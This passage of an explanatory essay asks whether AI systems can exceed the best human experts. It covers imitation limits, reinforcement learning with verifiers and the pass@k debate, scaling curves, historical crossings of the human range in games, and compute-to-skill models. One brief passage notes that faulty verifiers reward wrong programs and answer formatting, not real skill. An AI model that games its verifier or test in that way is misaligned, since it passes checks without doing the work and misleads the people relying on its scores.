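Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this argument into a proof. They imagine $k$ experts who each supply an equal share of the training examples, and a model that fits those examples perfectly. The model then reproduces the average of the experts' behaviour, so its expected score $R$ is the average of theirs:

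$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

A model that simply samples from what it has learned can't beat the best expert it learned from, because its performance is an average of the experts' performance, and an average can't exceed the highest value in it. More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

The argument is weaker when writers know something the model doesn't. Suppose a web page gives a large number followed by its two prime factors. The author picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model that reads the number first would have to factor it to predict what comes next. Perfect prediction of human text would therefore require abilities that none of the writers had. But training may not get anywhere near perfect prediction on such pages, and on ordinary questions it still rewards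 the model for predicting the mistakes people commonly make.

### Averaging out errors

A group can be more accurate than any of its members. If three judges each answer 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 34.3 percent of questions and exactly two are right on another 44.1 percent, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority would be right 92 percent of the time. But if the judges all make the same mistakes, voting leaves accuracy at 70 percent, and if three judges with independent mistakes are each right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35 percent.

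A language model can get a similar effect from its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of tokens. At temperature $\tau$, the probability $p_i$ of each option becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In the example with the common mistake, a temperature of 0.25 raises the probability of the right answer from 60 to about 84 percent, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to about 98 percent. At temperatures near zero, the model always gives the most common answer in its data, which amounts to a majority vote among the people who wrote the data.

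Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small Transformers on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. For each model, they left out players above a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, above anyone in their data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

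Low temperature raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. It raised the average chance of winning by only about two percentage points, but by much more in a few positions. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder at different moments, so that a vote among them removes the blunders.

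According to the proof and the experiments, this effect requires a low temperature, a best answer that is also the most common one, and experts whose errors differ. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, while a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Another possible explanation is that a network with 50 million parameters that plays without being shown the board may not get much past 1500, since two of the models stopped at about the same level despite having different teachers.

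In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues studied the same effect with invented facts. They created simulated experts who each knew a random part of a set of linked facts about fictional people and places and had false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each got 20 percent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right answer could be the most common one even though most experts were wrong.

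People often share misconceptions, and averaging doesn't remove them. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still outperform every individual if people write more about what they know, since lawyers, for example, then supply most of the text on law. A model may also combine facts known to different people. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, the model may be able to connect the two.

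These effects explain how a model can know more than any one person and make fewer mistakes, but they help least at the highest levels of skill. Most people can't solve the hardest contest problems, and the few who can may be outnumbered by those who share a popular wrong approach. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is about removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

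### Learning from results

The standard example of training that no longer depends on human examples comes from Go, a board game much harder for computers than chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, starting from random moves and given only the rules.

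In each round, AlphaGo Zero played games against itself, searching through possible continuations before every move to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next round's search stronger. AlphaGo Zero later won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

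The rules of Go determine who won, no matter how strong the players are. Self-play also keeps the task at the right difficulty, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. Neither depends on human skill, so there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

Language models can't copy this recipe exactly. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the number of possible answers is vastly larger than the number of moves in Go. A model that started with random tokens would practically never write a correct program, so it would never get a reward to learn from. RLVR therefore starts from a pretrained model, whose answers are at least sensible, and proceeds roughly as follows:

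1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same task, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It then makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely.
5. The process repeats on other tasks, and developers can move to harder ones as the model improves.

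In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the comparison in the third step is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 2 of 8 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a value of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so one rare success changes the model more than one common failure. The model doesn't need to see a human solution.

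If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every $A_i$ is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model may therefore learn nothing from the tasks it most needs to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of eight attempts will include a success only 0.8 percent of the time. The model also learns nothing from tasks it always solves, since those rewards are all equal too. Training needs a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and those tasks must get harder as it improves.

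RLVR therefore moves the limit from the skill of the human teacher to the verifier and the supply of tasks. People can set tasks that they can't solve. Anyone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, and in an optimization problem a program can compare two solutions even if nobody knows the best one. Most contest problems take more work, because somebody has to invent the problem and write tests that catch wrong solutions. But the setters have much more time than the contestants. At the 2026 AtCoder final, they set a problem that none of the human finalists solved, and the AI system's correct program still passed the tests.

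*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that models might get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training on data from their own interactions. That is plausible for code, where running a program takes little compute, but it only helps if there is a way to tell good data from bad.

A faulty verifier limits training just as a faulty test limits a benchmark score. If a test suite rejects correct programs, as many in SWE-bench Verified did, training discourages correct work, and if it accepts wrong programs, the model learns to write them. Training can also reward things that have little to do with the skill. Mathematical verifiers often look for the final answer inside a box, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that an untrained model's scores rose when they accepted a correct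 answer in any box, wherever it appeared. Some of the apparent gain from short RLVR runs therefore comes from the model learning to present its answers the way the verifier requires.

### Whether RLVR adds ability

Since RLVR can reinforce only what the model has already produced, it may do no more than make existing abilities reliable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate it, they sample $n$ attempts at a problem, with $n \ge k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

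$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The researchers then average the result over all problems.

Training can raise a model's pass@$k$ at small $k$ and lower it at large $k$. Suppose a test has two problems and the untrained model solves each in 5 percent of attempts. Training raises its success rate on one problem to 60 percent but lowers the other to zero. Its pass@1 rises from 5 to 30 percent, but the untrained model does better with 14 or more attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

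Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solved at $k = 128$ was about 9 percentage points higher before RLVR than after. The table shows how a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed during RLVR on a set of contest mathematics problems.

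| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the model kept improving on the problems it practised, but it gained little on new ones and lost coverage. On one contest with 30 problems, Yue and colleagues found that the untrained model solved 23, and the RLVR-trained model solved 19 of those and no others. They concluded that the untrained model could already produce the trained model's solutions.

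A model given hundreds of tries can reach a correct number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems. Passing a full set of program tests by luck is much harder, and the coding results showed the same trend.

Coverage declined less uniformly than their conclusion suggests. On the new problems, three of the six training algorithms they compared matched or very slightly exceeded the untrained model at 256 attempts. The clear losses came with longer training. ProRL (short for "prolonged reinforcement learning") disputed that longer training reduces coverage, and Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded what a model could solve.

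Chen and colleagues explain the losses as a side effect of which problems the algorithm trains the model on. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate it has practically no chance of failing 256 times in a row. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. On two benchmarks, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

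They also tracked problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total it could solve fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks. With no successes to reinforce, the method penalized the failed attempts, which makes all other answers more likely, including ones the model hadn't yet tried. GRPO can't do this because it scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so every score is zero when the whole group fails.

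This is good evidence that falling coverage isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence of new ability. At 256 attempts, the improved method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea beat the untrained model by 0.4 points or less on two benchmarks and tied with it on a third. On the fourth it won by 10 points, or three problems out of 30. Zero successes in 256 attempts doesn't mean a problem was out of reach, since a model with a 0.2 percent success rate would fail all 256 about 60 percent of the time.

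Cai and colleagues got a larger effect by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems near or just beyond the model's limit, showed it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with RLVR. On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The result suggests that a little outside help at the right difficulty can restart progress, but it doesn't show that RLVR can discover such methods alone, because the solutions came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, extends what the model can solve.

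If RLVR only made a model's likely answers more likely, sharpening the output probabilities of the model from before RLVR should give the same result. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, solved 10.0 percent of the problems per attempt before RLVR and 19.3 percent after. Sharpening, by a method that works like low temperature applied to whole answers, brought no consistent gain.

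They then let the untrained model write each answer but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4 percent of tokens and brought the score to 18.4 percent, or 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, produced 35 percent of the gain. When they kept that opening but used the untrained model's own first choice wherever the two models disagreed, the score reached only 14.7 percent. RLVR had therefore taught the model to make some choices it would not have preferred before, even though the untrained model wrote almost all the text.

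The combination also solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model. So it is possible to keep the useful choices that RLVR taught without the loss of variety that came with them, at least in a small model with answers limited to 8,192 tokens.

Studies of the models' internal workings also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the final distribution of outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. Both results could be true, because the first concerns arithmetic errors and the second concerns reasoning more broadly.

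Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so in a strict sense training never makes an impossible answer possible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds complex skills by improving simpler ones that the model already has. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million tries, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95 percent, the model solves the whole problem 36 percent of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but people using the model would call the result a new ability.

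This also fits a 2026 review of the field. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* argues that RLVR mostly sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. If so, results depend heavily on the range of training tasks, because a training set with few problems near that edge would make RLVR look like pure sharpening.

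If Yue and colleagues are right, RLVR is limited by what the pretrained model can already solve in many attempts, not by the skill of the best human. That limit can be far above the model's usual performance. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 69 percent of new problems in 256 attempts before any RLVR, compared with 28 percent in one attempt after the longest training, so sharpening alone could more than double its score. Human work would still matter because people wrote the text that gave the model its range, and further progress might require a larger or better pretrained model. None of these experiments included the much larger systems that won programming contests in 2026. Those wins show that training on results can carry a system past the best contestants, whether or not it adds abilities the pretrained model lacked.

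### How the returns scale

Amodei's statement that performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of reinforcement learning can't hold forever on a test with a maximum score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute* (2025) instead fitted sigmoids, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. The middle of a sigmoid is almost straight, so both can fit the same data for a while.

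*EdgeBench* (2026), a study from ByteDance, found the same shape in a different kind of learning. It covers about 38,000 hours in which agents built on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, worked on 134 long tasks in fields such as software engineering, scientific research and formal mathematics. Each agent worked for 12 hours at a time and received feedback from tests, simulators or hidden scoring. The agents' average best score so far, $S$, followed

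$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time spent on the task, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. For every model the curve explained at least 99.7 percent of the variation in the average score over time. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the remaining hours to within one point on a 100-point scale.

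These agents improved by keeping notes, running experiments and revising their work. The curve is evidence that feedback helps, because agents that continued from their own experience did better than agents that restarted independently. It does not measure returns to training compute, because the models' weights stayed fixed. The close fit is less surprising because a best score so far can never fall, and averaging 134 such records smooths out most of the long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs seen in individual tasks.

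The ceiling $S_{\max}$ is an estimate of where one model's average score would level off if its tools, feedback and tasks stayed the same. It doesn't depend on human performance and can be well above or below the human score. A different model can have a different curve, and *EdgeBench* reports that the speed at which new models learn from their environments has doubled about every three months. The test itself may also limit scores, as a saturated benchmark does.

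Early data often can't show where the ceiling is. For example, two curves with $\beta = 1$ could have ceilings of 50 and 100, and midpoints of 10 and 20 hours respectively. After one hour their scores are 4.5 and 4.8, a difference that noise could easily hide, but after 100 hours they are 45 and 83. The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Three other S-shaped curves fitted the ByteDance data almost as well as the sigmoid, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39, but they approach their ceilings at different rates.

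If a training recipe has a ceiling below the best human's level, though, more compute won't bring a system up to that level. With $\beta = 1$, a ninefold increase in compute around the midpoint takes a system from 25 to 75 percent of its ceiling. The next ninefold increase takes it to 96 percent, and the one after that adds less than 4 points. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. If training compute for one such recipe grew that fast, its gains would fall from their steepest to nearly none in about two years. Steady progress would then depend on changes that raise the ceiling, such as a stronger pretrained model, harder tasks or a better algorithm.

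### Continuation or change of method

The move to reasoning models in 2024 changed some parts of the method and left others the same. Developers already used reinforcement learning, but as Yue and colleagues recount, the reward used to come from human preferences, often through a second model that predicted which answers people would like. OpenAI's o1 was among the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning. The network was still a Transformer, and training still consisted of small adjustments to its weights, which supports Amodei's view that the move was more of the same scaling.

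The source of the reward did change. Predicting human text rewards a model for matching people, and a reward based on preferences depends on what people can recognise as good. A test suite rewards code that passes the tests, whether or not it resembles human work or people would recognise it as good. This is a change of method for the imitation argument, because the proof that a model can't beat its best teacher covers training to predict human text but not training against tests. The contest results also suggest a break, since GPT-4o was far below the average entrant and all the improvement from there came with reasoning models.

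Treating the move beyond learning from human work as a continuation of training makes the claim of steady progress easier to defend but less informative. A forecaster can then treat the rise from average entrant to first place as one trend and extend it. But "continued training" must then include new objectives, new sources of reward, and perhaps whatever developers invent next. A limit on what any one training method can achieve would not count against the claim, since someone could always answer that the next method is part of the same process.

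If it was a change of method, the relevant record covers only about two years, from the release of o1 to the AtCoder wins of July 2026. Progress before o1 is weak evidence about how far RLVR can go, just as AlphaGo's skill at predicting human moves was weak evidence about how well AlphaGo Zero would play. In that case, the second premise holds for programming contests because they have a good verifier and a large supply of problems. For skills without an automatic verifier, developers still depend more on human examples and judgement, so the imitation argument is stronger there.

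## How fast systems cross the human range, and what happens at its top

A good verifier removes one reason for AI progress to stop at the level of the best human. The third premise is that the last stretch before that level doesn't take much more training than earlier stretches, and a good verifier doesn't guarantee this. Several older AI systems went from beginner to champion, and their records show roughly how long that took and whether progress slowed near the top.

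### Crossing times in games and image recognition

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, dated when AI began and finished crossing the human range in several tasks. Its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts the start in 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed his program on television, and the end in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. Both dates are rough, since nobody knows how well Samuel's program played in 1956, and Chinook won the title by default.

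The chess record is better because it uses Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program from 1957 rated at about 800, the level of a human beginner. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but only in a single match.

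In Go, programs were better than beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, checked this end date for the crossing against a version from October 2017, which beat the May version in 89 of 100 games, a lead of about 363 Elo points. So even if the May version was somewhat weaker than Ke Jie overall, the October version was probably stronger than he was.

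AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the usual test allows five guesses at each photograph's category. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five untrained people try the test, and their median accuracy was 81 percent. The trained level came from one expert who had practised the categories and got 94.9 percent right.

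| Task | Beginner level | Best-human level | Years between | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | Perfect play known by 2007 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | Still improving in 2020 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | Still improving in 2020 |
| ImageNet | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 | Slower improvement to 2020 |

The ImageNet figure isn't really comparable with the others. Nobody makes a career of sorting these photographs, so the "trained" level is far less selective than that of a world champion. If people competed at sorting them as seriously as they do at chess, the human range would probably be wider and take AI systems longer to cross.

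Total crossing times don't directly test the third premise, which is about the rate of progress near the top, but chess ratings do, at least roughly. Programs gained about 2,100 points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the top program rating had risen another 656 points to 3558, or 47 a year. The 1957 rating has no clear source, and computers and humans mostly earn their ratings in separate pools, but on this scale progress did not slow noticeably once programs passed the best human.

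Progress on ImageNet slowed after systems crossed the human range. The best error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 15.3 percent in 2012 and 4.5 percent in 2015, then improved more slowly. But saturation of the benchmark would produce the same pattern.

### Whether the human range is narrow

Decades of steady progress through the human range surprised some people who had thought hard about AI. In *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On the scale he thinks matters for AI, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit close together near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the same argument.

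If the chart is right, an AI system should pass through the human range very quickly. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay by Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, illustrates this with hypothetical dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. The third premise would then be almost trivially true, because the gap between average and best would be tiny.

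The main reason to expect a narrow range of human ability is that human brains are nearly identical in design. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* lays out this argument and rejects it, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains what is wrong with it. Natural selection only gradually removes the harmful mutations that arise in each generation, so people would differ in ability however hard brains were to design. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. A brain-dead person may also have almost the same brain structure as a healthy one, but that doesn't mean an engineer could easily get from the first to the second.

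The same page offers some direct evidence that the range is wide. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Even runners, whose bodies have nearly the same design, differ by a factor of about two over 100 metres and four over a mile. AI Impacts concedes that training or qualities other than intelligence may partly explain the differences in intellectual work.

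There is also evidence that the human range is narrow. A participant in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum discussion, cites the psychologist David Wechsler's 1935 comparison of the best and worst out of a thousand people on many abilities that have a natural unit. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. But a factor of three isn't narrow or wide in itself. A runner 1 percent faster than the world record holder would barely differ on this measure, yet may be extremely difficult to produce. For AI, what matters is how much development it takes to cross the range, and neither Wechsler's ratios nor the similarity of brains measures that.

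Alexander had found Yudkowsky's chart convincing until he saw AI Impacts' records. He considers several ways to reconcile the two, and the one he finds most complete is that the chart is wrong and human variation is enormous. He imagines a zoological IQ on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reached 20 after five years and kept gaining 4 points a year would take another 45 years to reach Einstein, including more than 37 years between the village idiot and Einstein.

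The scale is invented, and Alexander shows that real measurements do little to settle which gaps between species are larger. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the gap from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2).

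His explanation also makes slow crossings less reassuring. If evolution made humans so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works. A wide human range would then delay the point at which AI passes the best human, but it wouldn't make further progress harder.

Another of Alexander's theories is that a system can be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so its average stays within the human range for years. That describes current AI well, since OpenAI's system and the human finalists had difficulty with different problems at the 2026 AtCoder final. Alexander thought the theory was true but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the average falls within the human range so often.

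Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He also notes that it took less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is much longer than a day, but much shorter than AI took to cross the human range in board games.

Some of his defenders blame the slow part on the training method. They argue that imitating human text quickly takes language models to an ordinary human level, but that going further requires better data or new research. On this view, a different kind of AI could still cross the human range quickly. The difficulty with this defence is that time horizons, a measure of progress, grew faster after developers moved from imitation to reinforcement learning.

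### Why old game programs may be poor guides

The long crossings in chess and draughts came from programs that worked very differently from today's models. A reader's comment on the Slate Star Codex essay explains why that matters. Early chess programs examined possible sequences of moves to a fixed depth. If each position allows $b$ moves, then looking $d$ moves ahead means examining about $N = b^d$ positions, so

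$$d = \frac{\log N}{\log b}$$

With 30 possible moves in each position, doubling the computing power lets a program search only about a fifth of a move deeper. If computers double in speed every two years, the program searches one move deeper each decade. Real programs skipped many branches, which let them search deeper, but depth still grew only with the logarithm of computing power.

Strong human players instead recognise which moves deserve attention and ignore the rest. AlphaGo learned to do something similar, and Go programs improved much faster once it arrived. As Alexander recounts, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, yet AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. The thirty-year average for Go therefore combines decades of slow progress with a very fast finish. That finish supports the third premise, though it depended on a new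 method and a wealthy company's computers.

Alexander replied that the comment made the records more mysterious, because there is no obvious reason for brute-force search and learned judgement to end up near the same human level. Another reader suggested that people stage contests between humans and computers only when both sides have a chance, which excludes tasks such as compiling spreadsheets. If so, the records over-represent tasks on which computers spent a long time near human level and under-represent those on which they crossed the human range in a few months.

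AI Impacts acknowledges that its best-documented cases are board games and that past crossing times are a weaker guide to the future if progress now comes from a different source. Calendar time is also a poor unit for comparing eras. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Over the 49 years of the chess crossing, that amounts to an increase of about 8.6 orders of magnitude. They estimate that effective compute now grows tenfold each year, and at that rate the same increase would take less than nine years. This calculation leaves out better chess algorithms and bigger budgets, but it shows how an equally difficult crossing could now take less than a decade instead of half a century.

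### What a tenfold increase in effective compute buys

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on effective compute, tries to measure the human range in OOMs instead of years. He proposes two models. In the first, each OOM improves a system's rank within a profession 20-fold. In the second, each OOM raises the system's skill by about 1.2 SDs. After $n$ OOMs,

$$r_n = \frac{r_0}{20^n} \qquad \text{or} \qquad z_n = z_0 + 1.2\,n$$

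where $r$ is the rank and $z$ the number of SDs above the average. In both models each OOM also pays for three times as many copies of the system, running 1.25 times as fast. A developer who put everything into quality might do better on rank or SDs.

The table applies the two models to a profession of 2 million people. It illustrates how they differ and isn't a forecast. The last row goes past the best human to someone who would be the best of everyone in 1,000 such professions.

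| Stretch | OOMs in the rank model | OOMs in the SD model |
|---|---|---|
| 80th to 99th percentile | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 99th percentile to the best person | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Best person to best of 1,000 professions | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The two models require nearly the same number of OOMs for the climb from the 80th percentile to the 99th. From the 99th percentile to the best, the rank model requires over 50 percent more OOMs than the SD model, which is about 15 times as much effective compute because each OOM is a factor of ten. This second climb is 3.3 times as long as the first by rank and 1.7 times as long by SDs. The third premise is false in both models if it means that the second climb takes no more OOMs than the first. If it means that each unit of skill takes as many OOMs near the top as lower down, both models assume it, but they measure skill in different units.

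The rank model and the SD model differ most at the very top. Going from 20th to first is a gain of about 0.63 SD, which takes one order of magnitude in the rank model but only half of one in the SD model.

Greenblatt first supports a figure of about 1 SD per OOM with exam scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SDs on the American law school admission test, by 0.5 on the SAT, by 1.0 and 1.4 on the two halves of a graduate admission test, and by 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5. The gains vary widely, and the exams have different reference groups, so 1 SD on one exam may not equal 1 SD on another.

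He also compares OpenAI's reasoning models. By his estimate, o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about 1 SD on Codeforces and on a school mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and he guesses a similar increase from o1-preview to o1. Later percentiles from El-Kishky and colleagues give less even steps of 0.92 SD and then 1.65 SD. The share of users ranked above the AI fell 3.5-fold and then about 55-fold, whereas the rank model predicts a 20-fold fall each time. The SD model fits better, as Greenblatt says, although part of o3's gain came from choosing among 1,162 samples for each problem.

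Another comparison, based on brain size, suggests faster progress. People whose brains are 1 SD (about 12 percent) larger score about 0.3 SD higher in IQ. A tenfold increase in brain size would take 20 such steps, which would imply a gain of 6 SDs. Greenblatt lowers this to as little as 2 SDs under other assumptions about how brain size relates to compute. He gives the comparison limited weight, which seems right because it extends a weak correlation among ordinary people to a brain ten times the normal size.

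AlphaGo Zero, the other comparison, went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a single training run. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations (SDs) for 2.7 times the compute, or more than 4 SDs per order of magnitude. Greenblatt warns that gains within a single run can look misleadingly fast, since a developer planning a shorter run would have chosen a different network size and training schedule. He also thinks the figure might be closer to 1 SD if the program couldn't search ahead during play.

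He prefers the SD model overall, but he expects it to predict faster progress around the top humans than history supports. He thinks the rank model may be more accurate in that range, which matters most for this question. Above the human range, he thinks the rank model predicts progress that is too slow. The best Go program that could be built today might have 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first one to beat the best human. He expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a player as good.

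OpenAI's climb to first place is a crude test of that doubt. o3's estimated rank in December 2024 was 175th, and an OpenAI system won the AtCoder algorithm final 19 months later. Improving from 175th to first takes 1.7 OOMs of effective compute in the rank model, and 0.8 in the SD model if the reference group is Kevin Weil's 40 million coders. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute rose by about 1.6 OOMs in that time, which is much closer to the rank model's figure.

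This is one case, and it combines results from two contest sites with different entrants. The system won by a wide margin, so it may have reached first-place level months earlier, which would favour the SD model. OpenAI's spending on contest skills may also have grown faster or slower than the industry average. Still, the result fits Greenblatt's suspicion that the last few hundred places take more training than the SD model implies. It also shows that the extra training can add about a year when compute is growing this fast.

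### Small gains in ability and large gains in output

The top stretch of the human range may matter more than the stretches below it, even if it takes a long time to cross. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a forum essay, argues this from Einstein's career. In 1905 Einstein published on light quanta, Brownian motion and special relativity while working full time at a patent office, though his brain was presumably built and trained much like other physicists'. The essay concludes that around his level, a small increase in ability can greatly increase what someone achieves, and that AI systems might therefore make a sudden leap there.

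A reader's objection that credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first weakens the argument considerably. A physicist who is only slightly better than the rest may therefore get a large share of the credit. Einstein's output would then reflect his lead over his rivals rather than anything special about his absolute level of ability. A system slightly better than today's best researchers might have the same advantage, but only until other systems caught up.

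Another reader points out that people faced little evolutionary pressure to be good at theoretical physics. A small change to a human brain might therefore bring a large gain in that skill. Developers already train AI models directly on abstract reasoning, so they may have no equally easy improvement left to find.

### Research taste above the best researcher

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a quantitative model that estimates how quickly AI systems will take over AI research and what happens afterwards. An important quantity in it is research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from their results. Anthropic reports that AI models are still worse than human researchers at judging AI safety research proposals, so AI has not yet fully crossed the human range in this skill.

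The model assumes that research taste follows a lognormal distribution. It sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs higher, a taste of 3.7. That person gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Someone $z$ SDs above the median then has a taste of

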